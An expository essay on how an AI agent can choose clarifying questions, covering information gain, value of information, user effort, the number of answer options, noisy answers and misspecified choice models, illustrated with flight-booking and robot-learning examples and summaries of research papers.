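# Choosing clarifying questions: information, answer options and the user's effort

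## The decision an agent faces before it asks

A clarifying question is one that an agent asks its user, before acting on a request, to find out what the user wants. The agent may be a chat assistant, a household robot or a program that books travel. It needs to ask because people seldom state everything they care about. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to book a flight to London, which leaves open the budget, the departure time and whether the traveller would accept a layover. An agent can guess these details from earlier trips, and may guess well, but a wrong guess can lead to a booking that is expensive to undo. However, answering a question about every detail could take the user as much effort as booking the flight herself.

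An agent that decides to ask must also choose what to ask and how many answers to offer. A user can answer "Thursday or Friday?" in a moment. A list of eight combinations of day and seat can settle more at once, but it takes longer to read and gives the user more chances to pick the wrong line. The agent can use information theory to measure how much uncertainty an answer removes, and decision theory to measure how much the answer improves its choice. Neither measure includes the user's time, so the agent has to count that separately.

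### The parts of the decision

The user's *intent* is what they want. The agent cannot observe the intent, so it holds a *belief*, which is a probability for each intent it considers possible, with the probabilities adding up to one. The agent will eventually act, for example by booking a flight, sending a file or fetching a cup, and how good that action is depends on the intent.

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) analysed an earlier version of this problem in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, in which a decision maker, typically in business, must choose under uncertainty and can pay to learn more first. One of their examples is a buyer who must accept or reject a lot of 1,000 items without knowing how many are defective, and who may inspect as many as he likes before deciding. They describe any such problem as a game of four moves: the decision maker picks an experiment, chance determines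 its outcome, the decision maker picks a final act, and chance determines the state of the world, which fixes the payoff. For a clarifying agent, the experiment is a question, the outcome is the user's answer, and the state of the world is the user's intent. The user knows her intent throughout, so "chance" here means only that the agent cannot predict her answer.

Raiffa and Schlaifer's list of experiments includes a "null" one, in which the decision maker acts at once. An agent can likewise include asking nothing among its possible questions, as an option that requires no effort from the user and yields no information. It can then compare this option with the others in the same way, so it needs no separate rule for deciding whether to ask.

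For this kind of analysis, a question is the set of answers it allows. Each answer is an *option*, and *k* is the number of options. The wording matters only because it affects how likely a user with a given intent is to pick each option. A *choice model* is a formula for those probabilities. In principle, an open question such as "Any preferences?" also has options, which are all the replies the user might type. That set is too large to go through one by one, so Dong and colleagues restrict their agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

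The value of a question depends on what the agent would do after each possible answer, so the agent has to reason backwards. It finds the best action for each answer and only then compares the questions. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this preposterior analysis, in which the decision maker evaluates the beliefs he might come to hold before holding any of them.

All of this presupposes a list of intents, which someone or something has to draw up. Raiffa and Schlaifer acknowledge that a decision maker first narrows the field by intuition, and that formal methods then choose only among the remaining contenders. Omissions are serious for a clarifying agent because an intent left off the list has probability zero, and no answer can raise it under the updating rule described next.

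### How an answer changes a belief

The updating rule is Bayes' rule:

P(intent | answer) = P(intent) × P(answer | intent) / P(answer)

The left side is the probability of an intent once the agent has the answer. On the right, P(intent) is the agent's belief before the answer, and P(answer | intent) comes from the choice model. P(answer) is the overall probability of that answer, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

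Suppose a user tells an agent to send a draft to Sam, and the address book has two Sams, a colleague and a friend. The agent has no reason to favour either, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. It asks whether the draft is for work. Users who mean the colleague would say yes nine times in ten. Users who mean the friend would say yes three times in ten, because people sometimes ask friends to look over their work.

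The user says yes. The agent multiplies 0.5 by 0.9 to get 0.45 for the colleague, and 0.5 by 0.3 to get 0.15 for the friend. It then divides each product by their sum, 0.60, which is the overall chance of a yes. This gives 0.75 for the colleague and 0.25 for the friend, so the agent now considers the colleague more likely but isn't sure.

How much did it learn? The usual unit is the bit, and the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced to study telegraphs and telephones. (He credits the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey.) If the possible intents have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of the belief in bits is

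H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Two equally likely possibilities make one bit of uncertainty, four make two and eight make three. Each doubling adds a bit because it takes one more yes-or-no answer to narrow the possibilities to one. The agent's uncertainty about Sam was therefore 1 bit before the question. The yes changed the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, which leaves 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 bits. It removed roughly 0.19 bits. A no would have moved the belief further, to 0.125 for the colleague and 0.875 for the friend, and left about 0.54 bits. The agent cannot know beforehand which answer it will get, so it has to judge a question by an average over the answers.

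Shannon showed that entropy has properties one would want in a measure of uncertainty. It is zero only when one possibility is certain, and for a given number of possibilities it is greatest when all are equally likely. Splitting a choice into stages also leaves the total unchanged, as long as each stage is weighted by the probability of reaching it. In his example, three outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 1.46 bits. One gets the same total by first settling whether the outcome is the most likely one (1 bit) and then, in the half of cases where it is not, choosing between the other two at odds of two to one (0.92 bits, counted half). He proved that, up to the choice of unit, entropy is the only measure that meets this requirement and two milder ones, which are that it vary continuously with the probabilities and grow with the number of equally likely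 possibilities. He put little weight on the proof, though, and thought the real justification for the definition lay in its implications.

When a question has several parts, the joint entropy of two unknowns equals the sum of their entropies if they are independent, but is smaller if they are related, because learning one gives information about the other. A traveller who wants a window seat only on morning flights reveals part of her seat preference when she names a departure time.

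### A booking agent with four possible moves

A traveller asks an agent to book her usual flight. The agent has her passport details and knows the route, but it doesn't know whether she wants to fly on Thursday or Friday, or which of four kinds of seat she wants (window or aisle, at the front or at the back). Her calendar is clear on both days and her past bookings show no pattern, so the agent treats the two dates as equally likely, the four seats as equally likely, and the date as independent of the seat. This gives eight possible intents, each with probability 1/8. The agent's uncertainty is 1 bit about the date and 2 bits about the seat, for a total of 3 bits.

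Booking the wrong date means a loss of 20 units, and booking the wrong seat means a loss of 1. The units could be dollars or minutes of the traveller's time; only the proportions matter, as long as everything uses the same unit. The figures measure what Raiffa and Schlaifer call opportunity loss, the shortfall from the best act the decision maker could have chosen had he known the true state, so a correct booking has a loss of zero. If the two losses add, a booking wrong in both respects has a loss of 21. Whichever of the eight bookings the agent makes, it would be right for one intent, wrong only in the seat for three, wrong only in the date for one, and wrong in both for three.

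The agent can book at once or put one of three questions first.

| Move | Options (k) | Intents still possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | none | 8 |
| Ask about the date | 2 | 4 |
| Ask about the seat | 4 | 2 |
| Ask about both at once | 8 | 1 |

The last column assumes a traveller who knows what she wants and always picks the option that matches it. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent then only has to strike out every intent that contradicts the answer and share the probability equally among the rest. Real users misread lists and change their minds, so with them the agent would have to keep some probability on the intents that contradict the answer.

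The example is also limited by its assumption that the booking is final. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also covers the case where the user can correct the agent after it has acted. The agent then learns something from a wrong action, and asking first may gain nothing. If the airline let passengers change the date for free with one tap, 20 units would greatly overstate the loss from a wrong guess.

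The example is useful because the agent is more unsure about the seat than about the date, even though the date matters far more.

### What the agent learns, what that is worth, and what it costs

An agent choosing among these moves needs three separate quantities. *Expected information gain* is how much the answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the user's intent on average, in bits. *Value of information* is how much the answer would improve the outcome of the agent's action on average, ignoring the cost of asking. *User cost* is the time and effort the question takes and the annoyance it causes. *Net value* is the value of information minus the user cost.

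An agent that knows more can usually act better, but a question can yield information without having any value. Suppose the traveller's airline assigns seats at random at the gate. Asking which seat she prefers would still remove all of the agent's uncertainty about her preference, but it would have no value, because the agent would book the same ticket whatever she said. Information gain depends only on the agent's belief and how the user answers, while value also depends on the available actions and how bad each mistake would be. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize agents that choose questions by information gain alone, because such an agent may score a question highly even when its answer has no bearing on the task.

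The two measures were developed for different purposes. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) applied Shannon's entropy to a scientist's beliefs before and after an experiment. He was concerned with experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to inform a decision, and a measure without stakes suits that purpose. Raiffa and Schlaifer had in mind a manager with a decision to make, and they defined the value of a sample as what it adds to the expected result of that decision. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard expressed the same idea as a price, asking how much a construction firm should pay to learn the lowest rival bid before bidding for a contract. Recent work on clarifying agents usually cites Howard together with Raiffa and Schlaifer for the value of information. Raiffa and Schlaifer claimed no priority, and thought it more likely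 than not that any given formula in their book had already been published.

To subtract a user's effort from the value of a better booking, the agent must express both in one unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought this was possible more often than people suppose. In one of their examples, a manager facing an administrative annoyance with no market price asks himself how many dollars he would pay to avoid it, and counts that sum as a cost. In another, a clinic director testing a new drug uses the number of patients cured to value both the final choice of drug and the results for patients in the trial. The method requires each unit to be worth about the same across the range, so the tenth minute of a user's time must count for no more than the first. That seems a safe enough assumption for one short question about a flight, but it is doubtful for a long run of questions, since people lose patience.

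Current work on language-model agents keeps this structure. Dong and colleagues score a conversation by how well the final action suits the user's hidden goals, minus a cost for the user's time and effort in the dialogue. They argue that the choice between asking and acting should depend on the ambiguity of the request, the risk in the task and the load on the user. These factors do not correspond exactly to gain, value and cost, because ambiguity limits how much the agent can learn, while the value of an answer depends on both ambiguity and risk. An agent may be very unsure about something trivial, or nearly sure about something where a mistake would be disastrous, and it could not tell from the ambiguity alone which case calls for a question.

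## How much an answer can tell the agent

Written as a formula, expected information gain is the difference between two entropies:

expected information gain = H(intent) − H(intent | answer)

H(intent) is the entropy of the belief before the question. H(intent | answer), the conditional entropy, is the average entropy left after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. In the example of the two Sams, the agent starts with 1 bit of entropy and can ask whether the draft is for work. A yes (probability 0.6) would leave 0.81 bits and a no (probability 0.4) would leave 0.54, for a weighted average of 0.704 bits. The expected gain from asking is therefore 0.296 bits.

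The gain is an average, and a single answer can leave the agent less sure than it was. Suppose it had started out 90% confident that the user meant the colleague, an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. A no would raise the uncertainty to 0.99 bits, but a yes is much more likely and would lower it to 0.22, so the average is 0.34. Shannon shows in the *Mathematical Theory of Communication* that, on average, learning one thing never increases uncertainty about another, and leaves it unchanged only if the two are independent.

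### The same gain, calculated from the answers

The agent can also get the expected information gain by starting from the answer:

expected information gain = H(answer) − H(answer | intent)

H(answer) measures how unpredictable the user's answer is to the agent. H(answer | intent) measures how unpredictable it would still be if the agent knew the intent. Some uncertainty can remain because users who want the same thing may answer differently. For the two Sams, the answer is yes with probability 0.6, which gives an entropy of 0.971 bits. Users who mean the colleague say yes nine times in ten (0.469 bits), and users who mean the friend say yes three times in ten (0.881 bits), for an average of 0.675 bits. The difference is 0.296 bits, as before.

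The two formulas agree because an observer who learns both the intent and the answer can learn them in either order, and the total uncertainty removed must be the same:

H(answer) + H(intent | answer) = H(intent) + H(answer | intent)

Moving one term from each side of this equation to the other shows that the two formulas for the gain are equal. Information theorists call their shared value the mutual information of the intent and the answer. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses it to choose what to ask an expert who has three possible answers.

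The version that starts from the answers is often more convenient, because a question may have four options while the agent is considering thousands of intents. *CLARINET* (Chi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses it to score questions for readers trying to find a book they only vaguely remember. This version also shows more clearly what makes a question good. *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (2019), which uses people's rankings to learn how similar objects are, explains that H(answer) favours questions whose answers the learner can't predict. Subtracting the other term penalises questions whose answers would be uncertain even to someone who knew the true similarities.

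A shopping assistant studied by Padmakumar and Mooney (2020), in *Dialog Policy Learning for Joint Clarification and Active Learning Queries*, shows how such ambiguity arises. The assistant can ask whether the customer wants something pink, and an image classifier estimates how likely a yes would be for each garment. If the classifier gives every garment a 50% chance of counting as pink, the answer is as unpredictable as it could be, but the gain is zero. (Padmakumar and Mooney use natural logarithms, so their gains are in units of about 1.44 bits.)

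### A ceiling of log₂ k bits

The expected gain from a question with k answer options is at most log₂ k bits. This is because the gain equals H(answer) − H(answer | intent), where the first term is at most log₂ k bits and the second is never negative. A question reaches this maximum only if all k answers are equally likely and users with the same intent always pick the same option.

When the user's intent determines the answer, H(answer | intent) is zero and the information gain equals the entropy of the answer. Li and Fan (2024) prove this for any starting belief and any number of options in *Multi-answer Constrained Optimal Querying*, extending an earlier proof that assumed yes-or-no questions and equally likely possibilities.

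Each of the three questions in the booking example yields as much information as it can. The date question yields 1 bit, the seat question 2 and the combined question 3, which is all the uncertainty the agent had. *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) states the general rule that one variable cannot provide more information about another than the smaller of their two entropies. A question with sixteen options would therefore still give the booking agent at most 3 bits.

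Unequal answers lower the gain. Suppose the traveller's past bookings did show a pattern, and the agent now expects her to want a front aisle seat with probability 0.7 and each of the other three seats with probability 0.1. The seat question still has four options, but its gain is

0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 3 × 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36 bits

The answer still fully determines the seat, but the gain is smaller because the agent knew more to begin with. The agent could learn more from a different set of four options: front aisle on Thursday, front aisle on Friday, another seat on Thursday, and another seat on Friday. These have probabilities of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, and the gain is 1.88 bits.

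For yes-or-no questions, *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024) gives the familiar Twenty Questions advice to rule out half the candidates. An agent that instead proposes one of the eight bookings and asks "Is this right?" has a one in eight chance of a yes. It can expect 0.54 bits of information, about half of what it would get by asking about the date.

Often no available question splits the possibilities evenly. Li and Fan tested their method on a version of Battleship in which two players hide ships on the same board and a third player's shot can hit one player's ship, hit the other's, or miss. With three possible results, a shot gives at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. They generated 3¹² (about 531,000) possible boards, so a player would need at least twelve shots on average to identify the right one. However, most early shots miss, and because the player expects this, they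 reveal little. In one game they illustrate, four positions were still possible for one ship after sixteen shots.

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) reach the same rule for language-model agents in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*. If all solutions to a task are equally likely and a question has n answers, the best question divides the solutions into n equal groups. The gain is then log n, which fits their remark that more answers can mean more information. They misleadingly give the maximum gain as proportional to log(|H|/n), where |H| is the number of solutions. That is the uncertainty left after the answer, and it falls as n rises.

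### Do more options convey more information?

Offering more answer options does not necessarily make a question more informative. A four-option question whose answers have probabilities 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 yields 0.42 bits, less than half as much as the choice between Thursday and Friday. A longer list raises the maximum information an answer can provide, but further conditions are needed to guarantee that the information gained does not fall.

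One condition is that the longer list refines the shorter one, meaning that it splits existing options into narrower ones. By Shannon's rule for splitting a choice into stages, the extra information equals the probability of the split option times the entropy of the choice within it. Suppose the agent expects a front aisle seat with probability 0.7 and asks only whether the traveller wants that seat. The answer yields 0.88 bits. Splitting "no" into the three other seats adds 0.3 × log₂ 3, or 0.48 bits, for the total of 1.36 bits calculated above.

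Splitting answer options into finer ones can add little information, but it never reduces it. Splitting every option in two adds at most one bit, whether the list grows from two to four or from eight to sixteen. Each extra option therefore raises the maximum information by less than the one before. A third option raises it by 0.58 bits and a ninth by only 0.17.

An agent should never be worse off for asking for a more detailed answer, because it can ignore the detail. This follows from the data processing inequality, which *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) summarises as the rule that processing a variable can reduce the information in it but never increase it. The comparison holds whatever the agent believed beforehand, and Lindley used his measure to compare experiments in this way. But it assumes that the user answers the longer list as accurately as the shorter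 one, so that a user who answers "Thursday, front aisle" is at least as likely to be right about Thursday as one who only had to choose a day. The argument fails if reading eight lines of text makes her more likely to tap the wrong day.

To add information, new options also have to separate intents that the old ones did not. Suppose the agent offers "Thursday", "Friday" and "the day before Friday", and travellers who want Thursday pick either of its two labels at random. The answers have probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so their entropy is 1.5 bits. Half of the travellers choose randomly between two labels, which accounts for 0.5 bits, so the gain is still 1 bit. An agent that used only the entropy of the answers would overestimate the gain. Kobalczyk and colleagues estimate gain by generating sample solutions, working out the answer for each and taking the entropy of the results. This works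 because they assume each solution has only one answer, counting rewordings as the same answer.

Overlapping options are a less obvious mistake. If the agent offers "window", "aisle", "front" and "back", a traveller who wants a front window seat can pick either "window" or "front". Suppose the four kinds of seat (front window, front aisle, back window and back aisle) are equally likely, and travellers choose at random between the options that fit. All four answers are then equally likely, so their entropy is 2 bits. One of those bits comes from the traveller's arbitrary choice between options, so the agent gains only 1 bit about the seat. Offering the four kinds of seat as separate options would give 2 bits with the same number of options.

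### Missing options and "Other"

Suppose the agent offers the four seats, and one traveller in ten wants something else, such as a seat with extra legroom. If that traveller has to choose one of the four and picks at random, the answers have an entropy of 2 bits, but 0.2 bits of that is noise, so the information gain is 1.8 bits. Adding "Other" raises the gain to 2.27 bits. If she picks it, the agent knows that none of its four seats will do, but has to ask again to find out what she wants.

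Leaving out "Other" can do more harm than just losing half a bit of information. If the agent believes its list is complete, it will treat her random pick as her real preference and become certain of the wrong seat. It will also calculate that "Other" adds no information, because it expects nobody to pick it. The formula gives the option a positive value only if the agent reserves some probability for wishes it hasn't thought of.

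Some users cannot pick any option because they don't know the answer. Chi and colleagues point out that ready-made answers may be little help to people who are unsure what they are looking for. If one user in five says "I don't know" regardless of intent, the information gain falls by a fifth. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave such replies out of their model for simplicity, but suggest that an agent could penalise questions whose answers would be uncertain even if the solution were known, which is what subtracting H(answer | intent) does.

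### Ticking, ranking and answering freely

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on how much an answer can tell the agent in any format where the possible answers can be counted. With n items on the screen, a user who may tick any number of them has 2ⁿ possible answers, and a user who ranks them all has n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1).

| Format | Possible answers | Most bits, 4 items | Most bits, 8 items |
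|---|---|---|---|
| Compare one pair | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pick one | n | 2 | 3 |
| Pick any number | 2ⁿ | 4 | 8 |
| Rank all | n! | 4.6 | 15.3 |

*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) compares ranking with pairwise comparisons and with sorting items into groups. Only a full ranking puts every item in order. Seven items have 5,040 possible orders, so a ranking yields at most 12.3 bits. It contains the results of 21 pairwise comparisons, but these provide fewer than 21 bits because many of the results follow from others. For example, if a user prefers A to B and B to C, the agent can infer that she prefers A to C.

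An agent that uses only pairwise comparisons gets at most one bit from each, so it needs at least five comparisons to rank four items. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) shows how structure in people's preferences can lower this minimum. If a few underlying dimensions determine the order, most orders are impossible, and the number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

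The agent may not need all the information in a ranking. If the booking agent only needs to know which of four equally likely seats the traveller likes best, a full ranking gives it 2 bits about that, the same as if she had picked one seat. The other 2.6 bits give the order of the three remaining seats. That order would be useful if her favourite might be sold out, but then the agent should define the intent as the whole ranking.

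An open question has no fixed number of options k, so the only firm limit on how much the answer can tell the agent is the agent's uncertainty about the intent. The user can also mention something the agent would never have listed. Typed replies vary widely, but much of that variation is in the wording, and subtracting H(answer | intent) removes it.

Kobalczyk and colleagues compared open and binary questions in a setting where the answers were always correct. Language models had to write programs from incomplete descriptions and could ask four questions. For binary questions, the model proposed a test case, and a reference program confirmed or rejected it. For open questions, the model supplied an input, and the reference program returned the correct output. The open questions could be more informative, as the theory predicts, but Kobalczyk and colleagues add that answering them would take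 a person more mental effort.

Chi and colleagues gave their system nine questions to find one of 1,877 books for a simulated reader. Nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 512 books, so the system also had to rely on the reader's initial description. One baseline chose questions by expected information gain, and another favoured questions likely to change the agent's belief. The second asked more yes-or-no questions and still found the right book more often. Chi and colleagues suggest that the better type of question may depend on how users respond and how robust the retrieval system is.

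Information gain alone gives an agent no reason to shorten a list. If the user answers perfectly, dividing the options more finely never reduces the gain, so the agent might as well offer all eight bookings, or all 1,877 books. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that listing every solution would be neither natural nor user-friendly. They subtract a penalty from each question's gain, but keep it constant in their experiments, so longer lists are penalized no more than short ones. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) restricts evaluators to simple ratings and pairwise comparisons to keep their mental load low, and allows the two formats to differ in accuracy and effort. The reason to limit the number of options has to come from the user's effort and accuracy, or from low stakes, as when the extra information would only settle the choice of seat.

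## Hard questions and unreliable answers

A question can be ideal in theory even though nobody can answer it accurately. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to move when it reaches for a plate. The robot considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the one its user wants. If it asked whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, a perfect answer would rule out half of the possibilities and give it one bit of information, the most that two options allow. But the two movements look the same to her, so she can only guess.

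### Answers as noisy choices

To allow for such guesses, the agent needs a choice model that links the user's accuracy to how much the options differ. The usual one is the logit model, also known as the Boltzmann model:

P(option i) = exp(β × vᵢ) / [exp(β × v₁) + … + exp(β × vₖ)]

Here vᵢ is how good option i is for a user with a given intent, and β (beta) describes how reliably she picks the best one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains the two extremes: when β is zero the user chooses completely at random, and as β approaches infinity she always picks the best option. With two options, only the difference in value matters:

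P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference))

Suppose β is 1 and each metre per second away from the user's preferred speed reduces the value to her by one unit. If she wants 8 m/s, then 5.1 is better than 4.9 by only 0.2 units, and she picks it 55% of the time. If the choice is between 2.5 and 7.5 m/s, she picks 7.5 more than 99% of the time. Users who prefer a speed near the middle find this second question harder, and someone who wants 5.5 m/s answers it correctly 73% of the time. Averaged over all the speeds a user might want, the second question still has an expected gain of 0.74 bits, compared with 0.007 bits for "4.9 or 5.1?". Before it knows her preferred speed, the robot is equally uncertain about the answer to each question, so the whole difference comes from H(answer | intent), the uncertainty that would remain if it knew what she wanted.

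R. Duncan Luce derived the model in 1959 from an axiom about choice. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) gives an equivalent condition: the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what else is on the list. This condition is convenient but sometimes implausible. Suppose a traveller doesn't mind whether she flies on Thursday or Friday, and picks each half the time. If the agent now lists Thursday twice under different names, the odds between any two lines must stay even, so the model predicts that she will pick each line a third of the time and fly on Thursday two thirds of the time. *LESS is More* (2020) describes this as the duplicates problem, and mentions extensions of the model that group similar options together.

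### How errors reduce the information gain

An agent that knows only how often users pick the wrong option can still calculate the gain. Suppose that all k options are equally likely to be right, that users pick a wrong one with probability e whatever their intent, and that these errors fall evenly on the k − 1 wrong options. Then

expected information gain = log₂ k − h(e) − e × log₂(k − 1)

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about whether something with probability e will happen. The formula is another case of H(answer) − H(answer | intent). All k answers are equally likely, so H(answer) is log₂ k. If the agent knew the intent, it would still be unsure whether the user would slip, which accounts for h(e). In the fraction e of cases where she does slip, it would also be unsure which of the k − 1 wrong options she would pick.

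Researchers who build brain-computer interfaces, which let people select items on a screen using brain signals, rate their systems with the same formula. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* calls it the standard equation, and *An Efficient Frequency Recognition Method Based on Likelihood Ratio Test* states the assumptions listed above.

| Error rate | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
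|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 bits | 2.00 bits | 3.00 bits |
| 5% | 0.71 | 1.63 | 2.57 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.37 | 2.25 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.96 | 1.72 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.79 | 1.49 |

At the same error rate, the longer list is more informative. But users are likely to make more errors with a longer list, so the two lists should be compared at different error rates. Eight options with 20% errors give 1.72 bits, slightly more than the 1.63 bits from four options with 5% errors. If the error rate for eight options rises to 25%, the gain falls to 1.49 bits and the shorter list is better. Eight options match four options with 5% errors when the error rate for the longer list is just under 22%.

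In the booking example, an eight-option question with 20% errors would also make the agent less sure of the day. Four of the seven wrong bookings are for the wrong day, so the traveller would be booked for the wrong day about 11% of the time. She would probably make far fewer mistakes if the agent asked her only to choose Thursday or Friday.

The logit model predicts that errors increase with the length of the list, even if every wrong option is clearly worse than the right one, because a longer list has more wrong options that the user might choose by mistake. Suppose β is 1 and the right option is 3 units better than each of the others. The user then errs 5% of the time with two options, 13% with four, 26% with eight and 43% with sixteen. The corresponding information gains are 0.72, 1.24, 1.45 and 1.34 bits, so going from eight options to sixteen loses information.

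Experiments on perception have found limits on how many categories people can use reliably. According to *Autocorrelation in category judgement*, people cannot identify more than about five stimuli on a single scale without error. *Beauty isn't special* cites experiments in which listeners could reliably sort tones into only six categories, or 2.6 bits, when the tones differed only in pitch, however wide the range. They could use more categories when the tones differed in several ways. These limits apply most directly when an agent asks its user to rate something on a long scale. They are less relevant to a list of flights, where the user can read and compare the options.

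The formula also gives the lowest possible gain for a given error rate, because errors that follow a pattern leave the agent less uncertain. If users who make a mistake always pick the option just below the right one, a question with eight options and a 20% error rate gives 2.28 bits instead of 1.72. But the agent benefits only if its choice model includes the pattern.

### Choosing questions that are easy to answer

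In *Asking Easy Questions*, a robot learns a user's reward function, a formula that scores each movement by how well it suits her. The score is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from obstacles, and the unknown weights represent what she wants. The robot shows her a few movements and asks which she likes best. Bıyık and colleagues compare two ways of choosing which movements to show.

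The older method, volume removal, favours the question whose answer should eliminate the largest share of the robot's belief. If the robot expects the k answers with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the score of a question is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

The sum of squares is smallest when all k answers are equally likely, so no question can score more than 1 − 1/k. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with k identical options reaches this maximum. The user has no reason to prefer any option, so she picks at random, which makes all the answers equally likely but teaches the robot nothing. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question tends to stop at another question that scores well and isn't useless.

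Information gain avoids this problem. Bıyık and colleagues describe it as the robot's uncertainty about what the user will say minus the user's own uncertainty when she answers. Suppose two questions each have two equally likely answers. On the first, every user is equally likely to pick either option. On the second, half of the users are sure of one option and half are sure of the other. Volume removal gives both questions its top score of 1/2, but the first has a gain of 0 bits and the second a gain of 1 bit. The robot therefore prefers easy questions without an extra term that rewards easiness. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a follow-up, stresses that this preference is not a heuristic addition, since the robot needs accurate answers to learn well.

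Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods in four simulated environments: an abstract system with six state variables, a car driving near another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching among obstacles. In each, they simulated 100 users with random weights and measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones. Robots that used information gain learned faster in all four. Their simulated users also made fewer mistakes, averaging 2.8 to 3.5 depending on the environment, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 for volume removal. The difference was largest in the early questions. However, information gain led to only slightly fewer mistakes than picking questions at random. Much of the gap therefore comes from volume removal selecting hard questions.

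The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Each participant first ranked the features, to encourage consistent preferences, and then answered 30 questions in random order, half from each method, without knowing which method had produced each question. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. They also reported fewer pairs that they could not tell apart, and this difference was significant in the two simulations. At the end of each simulation, they watched one movement optimised for each set of learned weights, and on average preferred the one based on information gain.

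Every one of these experiments offered exactly two movements at a time. They are good evidence that similar options lead to bad answers, but they do not show how accuracy changes with the number of options. (The paper also gives a rule for when the robot should stop asking.)

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to testing the effect of the number of options. It compares a choice between two movements with a demonstration, in which a person shows the robot what to do and so in effect picks from all possible movements. In simulations, demonstrations were the most informative when people were reliable, but two-way comparisons were more informative when people were very noisy. This was true even when β was the same for both. Someone who chooses almost at random from a huge set will probably pick an uninformative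 movement, whereas a robot that offers only two can leave out the uninformative ones. The same reasoning favours a short, well-chosen list for an unreliable user, although the paper did not compare lists of different lengths.

### Questions the user cannot answer

Some questions are hard, even when the options are distinct, because the user doesn't have the information. A guess is then worse than "I don't know", because the agent may mistake it for knowledge.

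Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied such questions in software engineering, where an agent must fix a problem a user has reported. They took 500 reports from a standard benchmark and had GPT-5 rewrite each one without some of its information. GPT-5 and a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, then asked clarifying questions. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the missing information. "Which Python version?" is typically answerable, while "What is the optimal version?" is not. Users can usually share an error message or run a command and report the result, but they seldom know the order in which the program's internal components run.

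The agent's success rate levelled off as the number of questions rose, while the share of answerable questions fell. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that useless questions may cancel out the benefit of useful ones. Another possible explanation is that models ask more questions about reports that are harder to begin with.

They also trained a small model to ask questions, rewarding it for several qualities, including answerability. With its help, the agent solved 36.8% of 250 tasks, compared with 22.4% when it asked nothing and 41.6% when it had the full report. When they removed the reward for answerability, success fell to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context. Their figures support this only weakly, though, because the share of questions that were answerable fell only from 37% to 34%. With an earlier version of the model, which had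 learned only from examples, the share was slightly higher (38%), but the agent solved just 24.2% of the tasks. That version asked half as many questions, and fewer of them concerned information that mattered for the task, so answerability evidently isn't enough if the answers don't help.

In this study, GPT-5 played the user and also judged which questions were answerable; no people took part. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may know more or less than their reports contain. A user with the problem on her screen could often find out something she had not written down, though it would take some effort.

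### When the choice model is wrong

An agent can recognise an easy question only if its choice model correctly predicts what users find easy. Bıyık and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that it matters a great deal. Whether the robot assumed the right type of irrationality affected what it could learn much more than which type people showed. In one example, a person walks towards a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a more distant one. A robot that assumes logit choices wrongly infers that she doesn't much want the distant reward.

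*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) constructs a worst case in which a person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but the learner's estimate is wrong by the full range of possible values. The example is contrived because it relies on a continuous range of actions and a person who overrates a tiny part of it. With a short list of options, a small error in the choice probabilities would matter mainly when the agent gives some answer a probability close to zero.

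The agent may also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that, in the most extreme case, a robot that makes this mistake moves its beliefs towards the opposite of the truth. Even when the agent displays the list itself, it does not know which options the user read. If she reads only the first three of eight options and taps the best of those, the agent will wrongly conclude that she rejected the other five.

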